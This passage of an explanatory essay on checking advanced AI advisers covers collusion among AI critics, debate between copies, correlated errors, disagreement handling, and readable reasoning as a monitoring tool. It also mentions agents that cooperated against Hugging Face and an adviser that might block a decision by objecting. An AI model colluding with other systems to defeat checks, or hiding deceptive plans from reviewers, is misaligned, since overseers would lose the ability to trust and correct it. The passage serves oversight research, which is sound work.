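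| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | They deal with one another repeatedly and see the results | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Knowledge | All of them know about these circumstances | They lack this knowledge |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the last column are practical and often useful for other reasons. For example, a company that wants reliable answers would use varied critics even if it did not fear collusion.

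Critics reply that if twenty systems are much smarter than people and would all gain by cooperating, they may find a way to cooperate that the designers never considered. This is a serious objection to any claim of certainty. But it applies only if the systems have lasting aims that cooperation would serve, and a service that only checks budgets may have no such aims. Neither side has experimental evidence from superhuman systems.

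Adding reviewers helps only if they would act differently from one another. Suppose each of twenty reviewers has a 10% chance of exposing a deceptive plan. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they are copies that all make the same choice, the chance stays at 10%. Protection against collusion therefore depends on diversity, as does protection against honest mistakes.

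Two-sided debate is rather fragile by Drexler's conditions, because only two systems have to cooperate, they are often copies, and they meet repeatedly in training. Their conflicting rewards are the main obstacle to collusion, but a model may not end up caring about its reward in the way its developers intended. Companies also increasingly use teams of similar agents that message one another throughout long tasks. The agents that cooperated against Hugging Face worked under similar conditions, although some of them refused to take part.

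Dividing the work among systems does less to solve the problems caused by shared training data. A planner, a critic and a monitor built from the same model will have learned the same things about bats, however narrow their roles. People also still choose between the plans, so they have to decide which system to trust when the systems disagree.

### When superhuman systems disagree

Suppose the ministry consults two equally capable advisers who answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81 of 100 questions, both be wrong on one, and disagree on 18. When they agree, the ministry can be almost 99% sure of the answer. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so the ministry learns that the question is difficult but still doesn't know the answer.

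If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the two systems disagree on only 9 questions in 100, but they are both wrong on 5.5, and the chance that an agreed answer is right falls to about 94%. Choosing the pair that disagrees less often would therefore mean choosing the less reliable pair.

Some disagreements don't need settling, because a safe option exists. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs gave different outputs. The ministry could similarly postpone the mosquito release, but people would die because of the delay. An adviser with the goal of blocking the release could also do so just by objecting.

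An outside test can settle some disputes between AI systems. A proof checker can resolve a disagreement about mathematics, and a field study might resolve one about what bats eat. Debate is meant to reduce every dispute to a small question that a human can answer, and it works where such a question exists. If the systems disagree about how an entire ecosystem will respond over thirty years, there may be no single step in the argument that a human could judge.

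When each AI model in a chain checks a more capable successor, people rely on the first model. But if it rejects its successor's advice and the successor gives a plausible defence, people still have to decide which to believe. Always believing the weaker, trusted model would be cautious, but people would then reject correct advice whenever that model failed to understand it. A third system could break the tie, provided it didn't make the same mistake as one of the other two.

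### What readable reasoning adds

Readable reasoning lets people see whether two systems agree for different reasons. Suppose both systems conclude that bats would cope without mosquitoes. If one relies on studies of bats' diets and the other on places where mosquitoes have already become scarce, their agreement is fairly good evidence. If both rely on the same paper, it is little better evidence than one system's opinion. People can tell these cases apart by reading the reasoning, provided it faithfully reflects how each system reached its conclusion.

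Readable reasoning also shows where two systems start to disagree. If their reasoning matches until one assumes that bats can switch to eating moths, the ministry knows what to study next, even though it can't yet say which system is right.

One developer's system could read another's reasoning, as the outside AIs do in the story of Alice and Bob, or an outside body could do so with its own systems. People could also require systems from different companies to communicate only in plain language, through channels that an outsider can read. This would make open collusion easier to notice. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which each debater can also inspect the other's internals and wins by presenting evidence of deception or other dangerous thinking.

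However, access to another system's reasoning or internals doesn't make a checker independent. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes on models' activations in place of the models' written verdicts, the rate at which two checkers accepted the same false statement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The whole improvement came from greater accuracy, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

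Reading each other's reasoning can make AI systems less independent. A system that studies another's argument before forming its own view may adopt the same mistake, much as METR's analyst agents took on the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. The ministry could ask each adviser for an answer before letting it read the other's reasoning.

Sharing reasoning between companies carries a similar risk. Developers keep the full text of their models' reasoning private partly because competitors could train on it. If competitors did, their models would probably become more alike, which would weaken the checks that sharing was meant to support. An outside body that is allowed to read the reasoning but not train on it avoids this problem. METR's pilot assessment has shown that such access is possible.
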